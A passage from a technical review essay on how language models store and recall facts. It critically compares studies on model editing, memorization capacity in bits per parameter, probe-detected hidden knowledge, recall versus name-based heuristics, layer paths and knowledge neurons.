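Before describing their editing method, Meng and colleagues suggest that a fact "could be equivalently stored" in whichever MLP layer one likes in the middle of the network, which seems at odds with searching for a location. The published version keeps this sentence, changing only the preprint's "We hypothesize" to "We conjecture".

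They had some reason to believe it. Earlier research had found that one can reorder a transformer's layers with little effect on its behaviour. All the MLP layers also add to the same running sum, which later attention layers read, and the sum does not record whether layer 14 or layer 18 contributed "Seattle".

But "could be stored" refers only to where someone can write a fact. Training may have put the fact in one of these layers or in several at once. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit is weaker evidence of where a fact was stored, because an edit at layer 17 would have worked whichever middle layer had held the old association.

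Meng and colleagues tested this by choosing one layer in the middle of the network and trying to write an arbitrary fact into it. Success shows that this layer is writable. "Equivalently" makes the stronger claim that the other middle layers work just as well, but when they repeated the edits at different layers, generalization to paraphrases peaked at layer 18. They present that comparison as confirming that associations "are indeed stored in the MLP modules" that causal tracing had picked out. Here "stored" refers to what the layers already held, whereas earlier it referred to what an editor can write into them.

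### Memorized but out of reach

Researchers can't easily check what GPT-2 XL stored from its training, because nobody controlled how often, or in what words, each fact appeared in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each person. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What major did Anya Briar Forger study?") and tested it on the other half.

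The model had memorized the biographies. Given the text up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token with over 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead gave each person five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

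To find out why, they used a nearly linear probe to predict each attribute from the model's last layer at several points in a biography. With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed near chance, at about 2%, until just before the employer's name, where it jumped above 99%. With five varied biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% as soon as the model had processed the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the model trained on one biography per person relied on a "flawed logic", in which someone born on this date who studied at this university must work for Meta. A birth date, city, university and major together nearly always single out one person, so during training the model could usually predict the employer without connecting it to the name.

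In terms of keys and values, Anya's employer is stored under a key that her biography produces but her name alone doesn't. So the weights retain the employer, and the start of her biography will extract it, but a question, which supplies only her name, mostly won't. A larger model of 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, did no better. Mixing the questions about half of the people into the original training did help. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about everyone else, still with a single biography each. Whether a fact is extractable can thus depend on what else the model was learning at the time.

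### Bits per parameter

Capacity measurements ask how much the weights retain in total. In a later paper of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, count the facts in bits. There are 300 possible universities, so a model that always gives the right one has learned log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. If it gives the right one a probability of only one half, it loses a bit. Summing over the names and attributes and dividing by the number of parameters *P* gives what they call the capacity ratio:

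$$R = \frac{N\log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here *N* is the number of people, $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's prediction errors on names and attributes. Each person's attributes come to 47.6 bits. For 100,000 people, each name adds about 10.6 bits, for a total of 5.8 million bits.

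When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Even at that lower rate, the 124-million-parameter model in the earlier experiment had room for about twenty times the biographical facts it was given, so lack of space wasn't why it failed the questions.

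A high capacity ratio doesn't guarantee that knowledge is extractable. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the knowledge in their main experiments as flexibly extractable, but those models were trained on many descriptions of each person. When each person had a single fixed biography, the ratio was still close to 2. They note in a footnote that almost none of this knowledge is extractable for other tasks.

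They also trained models with no MLP layers. After 1,000 appearances per fact, these models also came close to 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can retain facts without MLP layers. With 100 appearances, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. These results rule out the argument that facts must be in the MLP layers because no other component could keep them, but they don't show how GPT-2 XL, which has both kinds of layer, divides the storage of facts between them.

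Other experiments have produced figures different from 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models by training them on uniformly random data, which offers nothing to generalize from. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calls this a refinement of the earlier estimate, but memorizing random sequences is a different task from learning facts expressed in sentences, so both numbers could be right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data approach with its own family of transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. It describes its maxima as amounts the models achieved in those runs, so the architecture may be able to hold more.

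### Hidden knowledge

If a model gives a wrong answer, a probe may still find signs of the right one in its activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and some method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge according to that method is the fraction of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

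$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer scored higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An external method uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal method may also use the model's activations. Knowledge is hidden if some internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external one, by more than chance would explain.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Their internal method was a linear probe that predicts whether a candidate answer is correct, using the model's activations after it has processed the question and answer together. They compared the probe with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same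 probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct.

The probe had a higher *K* than the best external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

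One example question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma assigned "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The generation probability ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in three of these pairs, for a *K* of 0.375. The probe did so in all eight and ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

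The probe sees both the question of who makes the bus and a proposed answer, so the experiment shows that Gemma's activations distinguish a right answer from wrong ones once someone supplies it. That is closer to recognizing a name than to coming up with it. The probe also learned from about 2,000 other questions and may have picked up a rule of thumb, such as favoring a company whose name shares a word with its product. But it didn't simply learn what the model tends to say. Its correct training examples were the model's own first choices, so if it had learned only that, it would have ranked an answer the model never gives near the bottom.

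The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, and Gekhman and colleagues could try only three. Better external scores might close some of the gap. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980 on the "True" score, and a tie counts as a failure. A finer score might have separated them.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most so-called hidden knowledge is already visible in the output. They asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half didn't follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with a score of 0.89. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but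 usually by less when the conclusion was invalid. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

This objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues than it first seems. They compared rankings, which don't depend on any threshold, and the "True" score already uses the kind of output information that Villuri and colleagues recommend. The tasks also differ, since checking a logical deduction doesn't require remembering anything. Villuri and colleagues' other warning applies better. When their models wrote out conclusions in full, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

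Two recent studies suggest that activations offer little or no advantage. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that activations improved error detection in both models it tested, by 0.002 to 0.060 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations added at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. Neither study used Gekhman and colleagues' ranking of many answers to one question, so their results don't contradict the 40% figure. But they make it risky to equate a probe's success with storage. *LUMOS* (2026) comes close to doing so when it calls a probe's average score on correct answers "knowledge retention", since a probe that also gave high scores to wrong answers would do well on that measure.

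Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suspect that the right prompt may be enough to retrieve hidden knowledge. They count a fact as encoded if at least one prompt resembling the model's training text elicits it more than half the time, and as known if the model answers each of their four questions about it correctly more than half the time. The training-like prompts use the roughly 100 words of Wikipedia text that lead up to the fact. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The Wikipedia passage could help a model infer an answer as well as retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent inference by choosing facts that are hard to guess and turning off the models' reasoning, but a hundred words about a subject can still narrow down the possible answers considerably.

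## Recall: a right answer and the process behind it

In most of this research, a model recalls a fact if it gives the right object as the next token. Choe and colleagues define recall as the ability to generate the correct object by drawing on associations stored inside the model. The usual test checks only whether the object is correct, not whether the model drew on stored associations to produce it. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, relied on this test when they traced facts in SpiritLM, a model that accepts speech as well as text. From the facts that Meng and colleagues had selected for GPT-2 XL, they kept those that SpiritLM also answered correctly or nearly so. Other researchers use the word more loosely. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) classes the answer "New York" for the capital of the United States as "incorrect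 fact recall", so its use of "recall" includes false answers.

The recall rate also depends on how an experimenter collects the answer. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), some small models almost never wrote the right author of a book or founder of a company. On a much easier test, which compared the right answer with a random wrong one, the same models gave the right answer a higher probability at least half the time. Random guessing would also be right half the time, so we can't infer much from that minimum about what the weakest models know.

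*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a right answer that may not be recall. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books, was born. Or it may have learned only that people with names like hers tend to come from Sweden, in which case it would give the same answer for an Astrid Lindgren born in Minnesota. The answer depends on what the weights retain in both cases, but only in the first is the model recalling this fact.

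Language models are good at inferring origins from names. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, found that the models beat classifiers trained to sort names into 99 nationalities, and that when they got the nationality wrong, they tended to get the region right. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that they infer ethnicity as well from invented names as from the names of American voters, which rules out memory of the person as the explanation.

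### Sorting predictions into four scenarios

Saynova and colleagues built a method called PRISM to distinguish recall from predictions that only look like it. It sorts predictions by three criteria. First, the prompt must call for a fact, and the prediction must be the right kind of thing, such as a place name after "was born in". Second, the prediction must be stable, which they define as being among the model's three most likely tokens for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. Third, it must not depend on surface cues.

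They look for surface cues with three filters. The first checks whether the answer repeats part of the subject. The second gives the model the prompt "[name] is a common name in the following country:", or the same with "city", and flags the answer if it is among the ten most likely continuations. The third replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and flags the answer if it is still among the top ten. They also look up how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019. If it had fewer than 1,000 views, they assume the model has not memorized the fact.

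The combinations give four scenarios:

| Scenario | How the examples were chosen | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | "Benjamin later joined a number of": "other" |
| Guesswork | Little-viewed subject; the answer appears for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (it was Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Invented subject; a stable answer with one kind of surface cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" |
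| Exact recall | Well-viewed subject; a stable, correct answer with no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

Saynova and colleagues admit that their filters are imperfect, and their own examples of exact recall show it. One example includes the name Ong, a common surname in Singapore. Another is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan". Shibuya-kei is a style of pop music named after a district of Tokyo, so the model could infer the country from the name. The name filter misses this because it covers only people's names. Also, the 1,322 prompts in the exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL express only 191 facts.

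Saynova and colleagues then applied the filters to the 1,209 CounterFact items that earlier studies of GPT-2 XL had used. They found a surface cue in 510 of them: the wording of the prompt in 335, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. Judging by page views, GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorized 365 of the items. Another 816 had subjects with more than 1,000 views, and the page-view counts omit the remaining 28. The filters found a cue in 338 of the 816, which leaves 478 items, about 40% of the 1,209, with a well-viewed subject and no detected cue. Some of these could still be guesses, because the stability test needs several wordings of each fact and the set has only one.

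Some of the prompts practically contain their answers. One ends "professionally plays the sport of ice", which the model completes with "hockey", and another ends "expertise is in the field of quantum", which it completes with "physics". Meng and colleagues made these prompts by letting GPT-2 XL continue each text until the right object appeared, so the model sometimes wrote the words that suggest the answer. Eight prompts contain the word "not". GPT-2 XL got credit for completing "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the" with "French". In 22 items, adding noise to the subject made the recorded answer more likely, which would be strange if the model had been using the subject to recall it.

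Saynova and colleagues describe the 510 items in one place as "likely to rely on heuristics" and in another as items that may do so. The weaker wording is safer, because a filter can show that a cue was available but not that the model used it. The name filter also puts the subject's whole name into the test prompt, so it could pick up recalled facts as well as stereotypes. A model that can recall that Astrid Lindgren was Swedish would probably also continue "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" with "Sweden". The filter flagged the great majority of the 205 items about people, as one would expect if it was picking up both.

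### Tracing each scenario separately

If earlier studies mixed recalled answers with guesses, the sites they traced might apply to only some of the predictions. To test this, Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 GPT-2 XL predictions from each scenario and divided each effect by how much the noise had lowered the prediction's probability.

Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, the early site that Meng and colleagues had reported. For generic text, the MLP layers at that position had no special role. The late layers at the last prompt token mattered most for both generic text and guesswork, but their effect was much smaller in exact recall. For predictions based on heuristics, no position was decisive, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters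 gave essentially the same results.

Saynova and colleagues then traced a mixture of 330 exact recalls, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average again showed the early site, even though two thirds of the predictions came from scenarios that didn't clearly show it when traced separately. An average over correct answers can therefore hide many guesses. But the result also supports the original finding, because the early site became clearer once they removed the predictions that didn't appear to be recall.

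They also trained a small classifier to identify the scenario from the tracing effects at three token positions. Its accuracy was 72% to 78%, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it labeled 180 of 250 exact recalls correctly and 52 as heuristic answers. The classifier makes far too many errors to settle whether a particular answer was recalled.

It is less clear what the classifier and the tracing curves measure. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability predictions instead of high-probability ones, the last token became more important. Exact recalls tend to have higher probabilities, so part of the contrast between scenarios may come from differences in prediction probability.

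The subjects differ too, since all the heuristic examples are about people, towns and bands that don't exist, while all the exact recalls are about real things that many people look up. A network might process familiar names differently from unfamiliar ones, however it then finds the answer. Separating familiarity from recall would require a famous person whose name also hints at the answer, such as Astrid Lindgren. PRISM excludes such people from the heuristics set because they are real, and from the exact-recall set because of their names. This is a reasonable design, because Saynova and colleagues wanted clean examples rather than a verdict on every prediction, but it means the experiment doesn't resolve the case it started from.

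### Whether page views show what a model memorized

The use of page views goes back to *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), in which Mallen, Asai and colleagues asked ten models 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. They used page views as an easily obtained estimate of how often a subject appears on the web. For GPT-3, the correlation between a subject's page views and a correct answer was about 0.4. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is close in size to GPT-2 XL, it was only about 0.1. Such a weak correlation is a poor basis for a cut-off at 1,000, though it doesn't prove that page views are a bad guide to memorization, since a small model might get many answers right by guessing.

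Mallen and colleagues' results by relation fit the guessing explanation. The models did well on questions about which country something is in, regardless of the subject's popularity. The researchers suggest that the models used clues in the names. Three of PRISM's seven relations are place of birth, place of death and citizenship, where such clues are common.

Other researchers have directly compared page views with text frequency. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products occurred in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. The rank correlation with page views averaged 0.76, but they had picked the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent subjects of each type, and sampling only the extremes makes a high correlation easy to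 get. The correlation was 0.41 among the frequent subjects alone and 0.10 among the rare ones. Splitting the sample lowers the correlation by narrowing the range, but 0.10 is still very low. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.35 between page views and frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text. Page views can probably separate the United States from an obscure record label, but they are much less useful for deciding which side of a cutoff a fairly obscure person falls on.

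A single threshold is unlikely to suit all models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that how well models recall scholarly references depends jointly on model size and how often the topic occurs in training data. Larger models can recall references on rarer topics. Yet PRISM applies the same threshold of 1,000 views to GPT-2 XL and to a Llama model more than eight times its size.

The largest recent models seem to memorize most facts even from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it in its original Wikipedia context, and compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. The gap was larger for recall, where the model could answer ordinary questions about 63.3% of the encoded facts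 in the first group and 84.6% in the second. This suggests that, in these models, popularity now better predicts whether a model can recall a fact than whether its weights retain it.

Calderon and colleagues also found that recall depends on the direction of the question and on whether the model reasons first. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when a question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it ran backwards, from object to subject. In multiple-choice form, the backward questions were no harder for most models. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning helps a model find a stored fact. They grant that inference could partly explain the gap, because a model that lacks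 one fact about a subject may also lack the related facts it would need to work out the answer.

Looking for the training text responsible for an answer is a more direct way to test whether a model gives that answer because it learned the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. Their method compares the weight changes that a training passage would produce with those that would make a given answer more likely. They check a selected passage by training the finished model on it for one more step and measuring how much the answer's probability rises.

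Many of the most influential passages strengthened general expectations about names, common entities or the kind of answer a relation takes, rather than stating the fact. A keyword search was better at finding statements of the fact, but training on those passages raised the answer's probability less. As models grew and trained for longer, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact. For Lindgren, then, "because it was learned" may be a matter of degree, since a biography and a list of Swedish novelists could both contribute to the answer "Sweden".

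### A process in three stages

Researchers also use "recall" for what happens inside the model between the prompt and the answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known description, based on CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J each completed correctly. It divides the process into three stages. First, early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at that token extracts the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

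For the first stage, they converted the subject's vector at each layer into a ranking of the vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and measured what share of these occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten early MLP layers at that token cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. But for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

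"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tracks how information moves using attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across several consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. The paper therefore concludes that information about the relation reaches the last token before the answer is extracted.

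For the last stage, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top word in any attention layer's contribution to the last token matched the model's final answer. It did for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. Just before extraction, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some attention head mapped a token of the subject to the answer. They conclude that attention weights also encode facts.

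That last finding makes it hard to say when recall happens. If the early MLP layers put "Seattle" into the vector for the Space Needle, the model has retrieved the fact before attention reads it. If an attention head supplies the link between the tower and the city, the model retrieves the fact at the end, and both could happen for the same answer.

Mixed predictions are also a problem for this account. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the knockouts on their exact recalls, blocking the subject reduced the answer's probability by about 80%, more than in the original study. Blocking the other words in early layers reduced it by only about 15%. For guesses, the two reductions were about 40% and 50%, and for generic text 7% and 50%. They suspect that Geva and colleagues averaged over recall and guesswork, which would make the subject look less important than it is in recall and the relation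 more important.

Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of heuristic answers only slightly. This is puzzling because such answers depend on the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL predicts from the name Hirashima Hideyoshi that the person is a citizen of Japan. Saynova and colleagues don't explain the result. Information from the name may already have reached intermediate words such as "citizenship" and influenced the answer from there. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that knockouts can miss this kind of leakage, so a small effect doesn't show that the model ignored the subject.

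### Minimal paths to an answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, object that "retrieval" is "not well defined". It might mean a gradual accumulation over several layers, or reaching a state rich enough to yield the answer. They propose to study something more precise, the set of layers that have to process the subject before the model can answer correctly.

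Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". They start with a procedure they call locking, in which they take the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after a chosen layer and copy them unchanged into all later layers. The model processes the other tokens as usual, but when those tokens attend to the name in a later layer, they attend to the frozen vectors. The end layer is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" despite the locking.

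The next procedure, isolating, tests which of the earlier layers are needed. It uses a second prompt of the same form with a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Suppose the candidate path consists of layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives the starting vectors for "Angela Merkel" without processing by layers 1–3, and its output goes straight to layer 8. The experimenters insert the vectors for "Bill Gates" at all the skipped layers. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers did not have to process Merkel's name.

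A path is minimal if removing any layer from it makes the answer wrong. To find one, Hochman and colleagues begin at the starting vectors, make the longest jump that preserves the right answer, and repeat from there until they reach the end layer. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English", but a jump to layer 4 works, and the next one reaches layer 8. A minimal path isn't necessarily the shortest, and a fact can have several. To look for another, they repeat the search but let the path continue beyond the original end layer.

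They ran the search on 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean end layer of first path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of first path, counting the starting vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
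| Mean end layer of second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The early end layers are consistent with the general picture that a subject's vector gains its attributes early. Later layers may still change that vector in a normal run, but the model can answer without those changes. The title's "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than LLaMA, where about two thirds of the first paths use every layer up to the end.

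A further test is evidence against treating the end layer as the moment of retrieval. Hochman and colleagues took the vector from the end of the path and inserted it into all later layers, while giving every earlier layer the vectors for the other person. If that vector contained all that the model needed, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did not in 44.5% of first paths in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen. Locking had worked in these same cases because it leaves the layers before the end layer intact, so the model can also use the subject's vectors from those layers when it processes later words.

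Some of this failure could come from wrong information in the inserted vectors, since the words after "Bill Gates" may already point toward "English". Hochman and colleagues also tried putting the end vector into every layer, which removes the conflict. LLaMA still failed in 37% of cases and Qwen in 62.65%. This version also has a weakness, because early layers never normally receive such a highly processed vector. But both versions suggest that, for a large share of facts, the answer doesn't come from one finished vector.

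In about half of LLaMA's first paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to pass information about the subject directly to later tokens. In roughly 15% of all paths, the first layer had to do this, which surprised Hochman and colleagues because the attribute should not exist yet at that point. Perhaps the first layer passes on the subject's name itself, and later positions help find the answer.

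The second paths deserve more caution than the first. Hochman and colleagues note that a greedy search, which always takes the longest jump available, will miss many other combinations of layers, so their counts of redundant paths are probably too low. They also say it is unclear whether a model ever uses the second paths in a normal run, or whether they are "degenerate remnants of the training process". When the experimenters filled the skipped layers with the latest vector from the path instead of another person's, the first paths hardly changed, but the second paths ended about three to four layers later on average, at 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen.

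The prompts were checked only for a correct answer, as is usual, and answers were limited to one token. None of the PRISM criteria were applied. "Merkel" is a German name, so for some of the 2,000 prompts, the minimal path may be the one a model uses to infer a language from a surname.

### From paths to storage

Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is "stored in a distributed way across multiple layers", and they call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading. They also use the paths to explain why the best place to edit a fact can differ from its traced site. But locking and isolating change only activations, and a model can need more layers to produce an answer than it uses to retain the fact.

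They list several things a layer on the path might do. It may extract all or part of the attribute from the weights, prepare the subject's vector for a later extraction, or convert an extracted attribute into a form the rest of the model can use. Suppose one matrix in layer 4 links Merkel to German. Layers 1–3 combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into a vector that works as a key for that matrix, and layer 5 converts the result. The minimal path would have five layers, although only one of them stores the fact. We would therefore expect to find several necessary layers in a network like this one as well as in one with distributed storage.

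Second paths are better evidence of duplicate storage. If a model can answer by two paths that share no layer, then no single layer's processing of the subject is indispensable, and it is harder to defend the claim that the fact is kept in only one place. However, the figures of 80.1% and 82.7% count any second path that differs from the first, even if both share the one layer that matters. To argue for duplicate storage from paths alone, one would want to know how many pairs share no layer.

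Even if the paths were separate, the procedure could miss a layer's contribution, because isolating bypasses the layer only at the subject's tokens. The same layer, with the same weights, still processes every later token. If layer 6 is on neither path, it could still supply "German" at the last word of the prompt, once attention has brought the information that the sentence is about Merkel. The procedure would also miss the attention heads that Geva and colleagues describe, some of whose weights link subjects to answers, because those heads act at the end of the prompt. An experimenter could test this by disabling layer 6's weights at every position, or only the weights thought to hold the fact, and checking whether the model still answers "German".

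## What counts as one fact

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used ROME to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Whether the edit changed the fact therefore depends on whether the fact includes its converse.

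Anyone who searches for a fact's location has to decide what counts as one fact, because the search uses a set of prompts and tends to find whatever they have in common. That could be a wording, a subject, a relation or a whole triple. Much of the disagreement about where facts are kept comes from researchers holding different things constant across their prompts.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for individual neurons by keeping the triple constant and varying the wording of the prompt. A neuron in this sense is one key–value pair in an MLP layer, and its activation is the number by which the layer multiplies the value. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. It has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), a prompt could be "The capital of Ireland is ___".

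They scored each neuron at the position of the blank. In effect, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and added up how fast the probability *P* of the right answer rose along the way:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" keeps the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. Each fact has between eight and nine prompts on average, and the paper then keeps only the neurons that appear in at least a certain share of them. It starts this share at 70% and adjusts it in steps of 5 points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

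The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. That number doesn't measure how compactly BERT keeps a fact, because the procedure was tuned to give a number in that range. When Niu and colleagues left the share at 70%, the average ranged from 0.2 neurons for one relation to 29 for another.

Dai and colleagues found that setting the neurons' activations to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. These percentages are relative, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36, which will often leave the right answer as the most probable one. The suppression test also partly repeats the search that selected the neurons. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability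 lost when that one neuron is set to zero. The search therefore already selects neurons whose suppression lowers the right answer's probability, which makes the suppression test weaker evidence than the doubling test.

The neurons respond to more than the two names. The neurons for Ireland's capital were far more active on a web sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" blanked out, than on one calling it Ireland's most iconic destination. But at least some knowledge neurons seem to be specific to a relation rather than to a single fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. When Dai and colleagues erased the values of the 20 neurons that were identified most often for places of birth, BERT's perplexity on those facts (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) roughly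 doubled, while its perplexity on other relations rose by 1%.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also reports an attempt to change facts by editing the neurons it links to them. The edit subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and added a multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

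### A different set for each wording

By keeping only neurons that many prompts share, Dai and colleagues assumed that a fact has the same neurons however someone words it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested that assumption. They found the neurons for each wording separately and calculated a consistency score:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

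Suppose three wordings of a fact give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g}. Of the seven neurons, only *a* appears twice, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14. A stricter score would count only neurons that appear for every wording, and would be zero here.

Chen and colleagues counted a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold, and repeated the analysis with three search methods:

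| Model | Inconsistent by each method | Inconsistent by all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 60–61% | 55% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 82–85% | 77% |

These shares depend on the threshold, and the last column becomes 53%, 70% and 70% when the threshold is computed from the spread of the scores. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference between consistent and inconsistent facts, but splitting any list of scores in two produces groups with different averages. The scores themselves are more informative, because even the facts that passed the fixed threshold in LLaMA 3 averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so most of their neurons turned up for a single wording. Some of that inconsistency may be noise in the search. Agreement between the three methods doesn't rule this out, because they all build on the same kind of integral.

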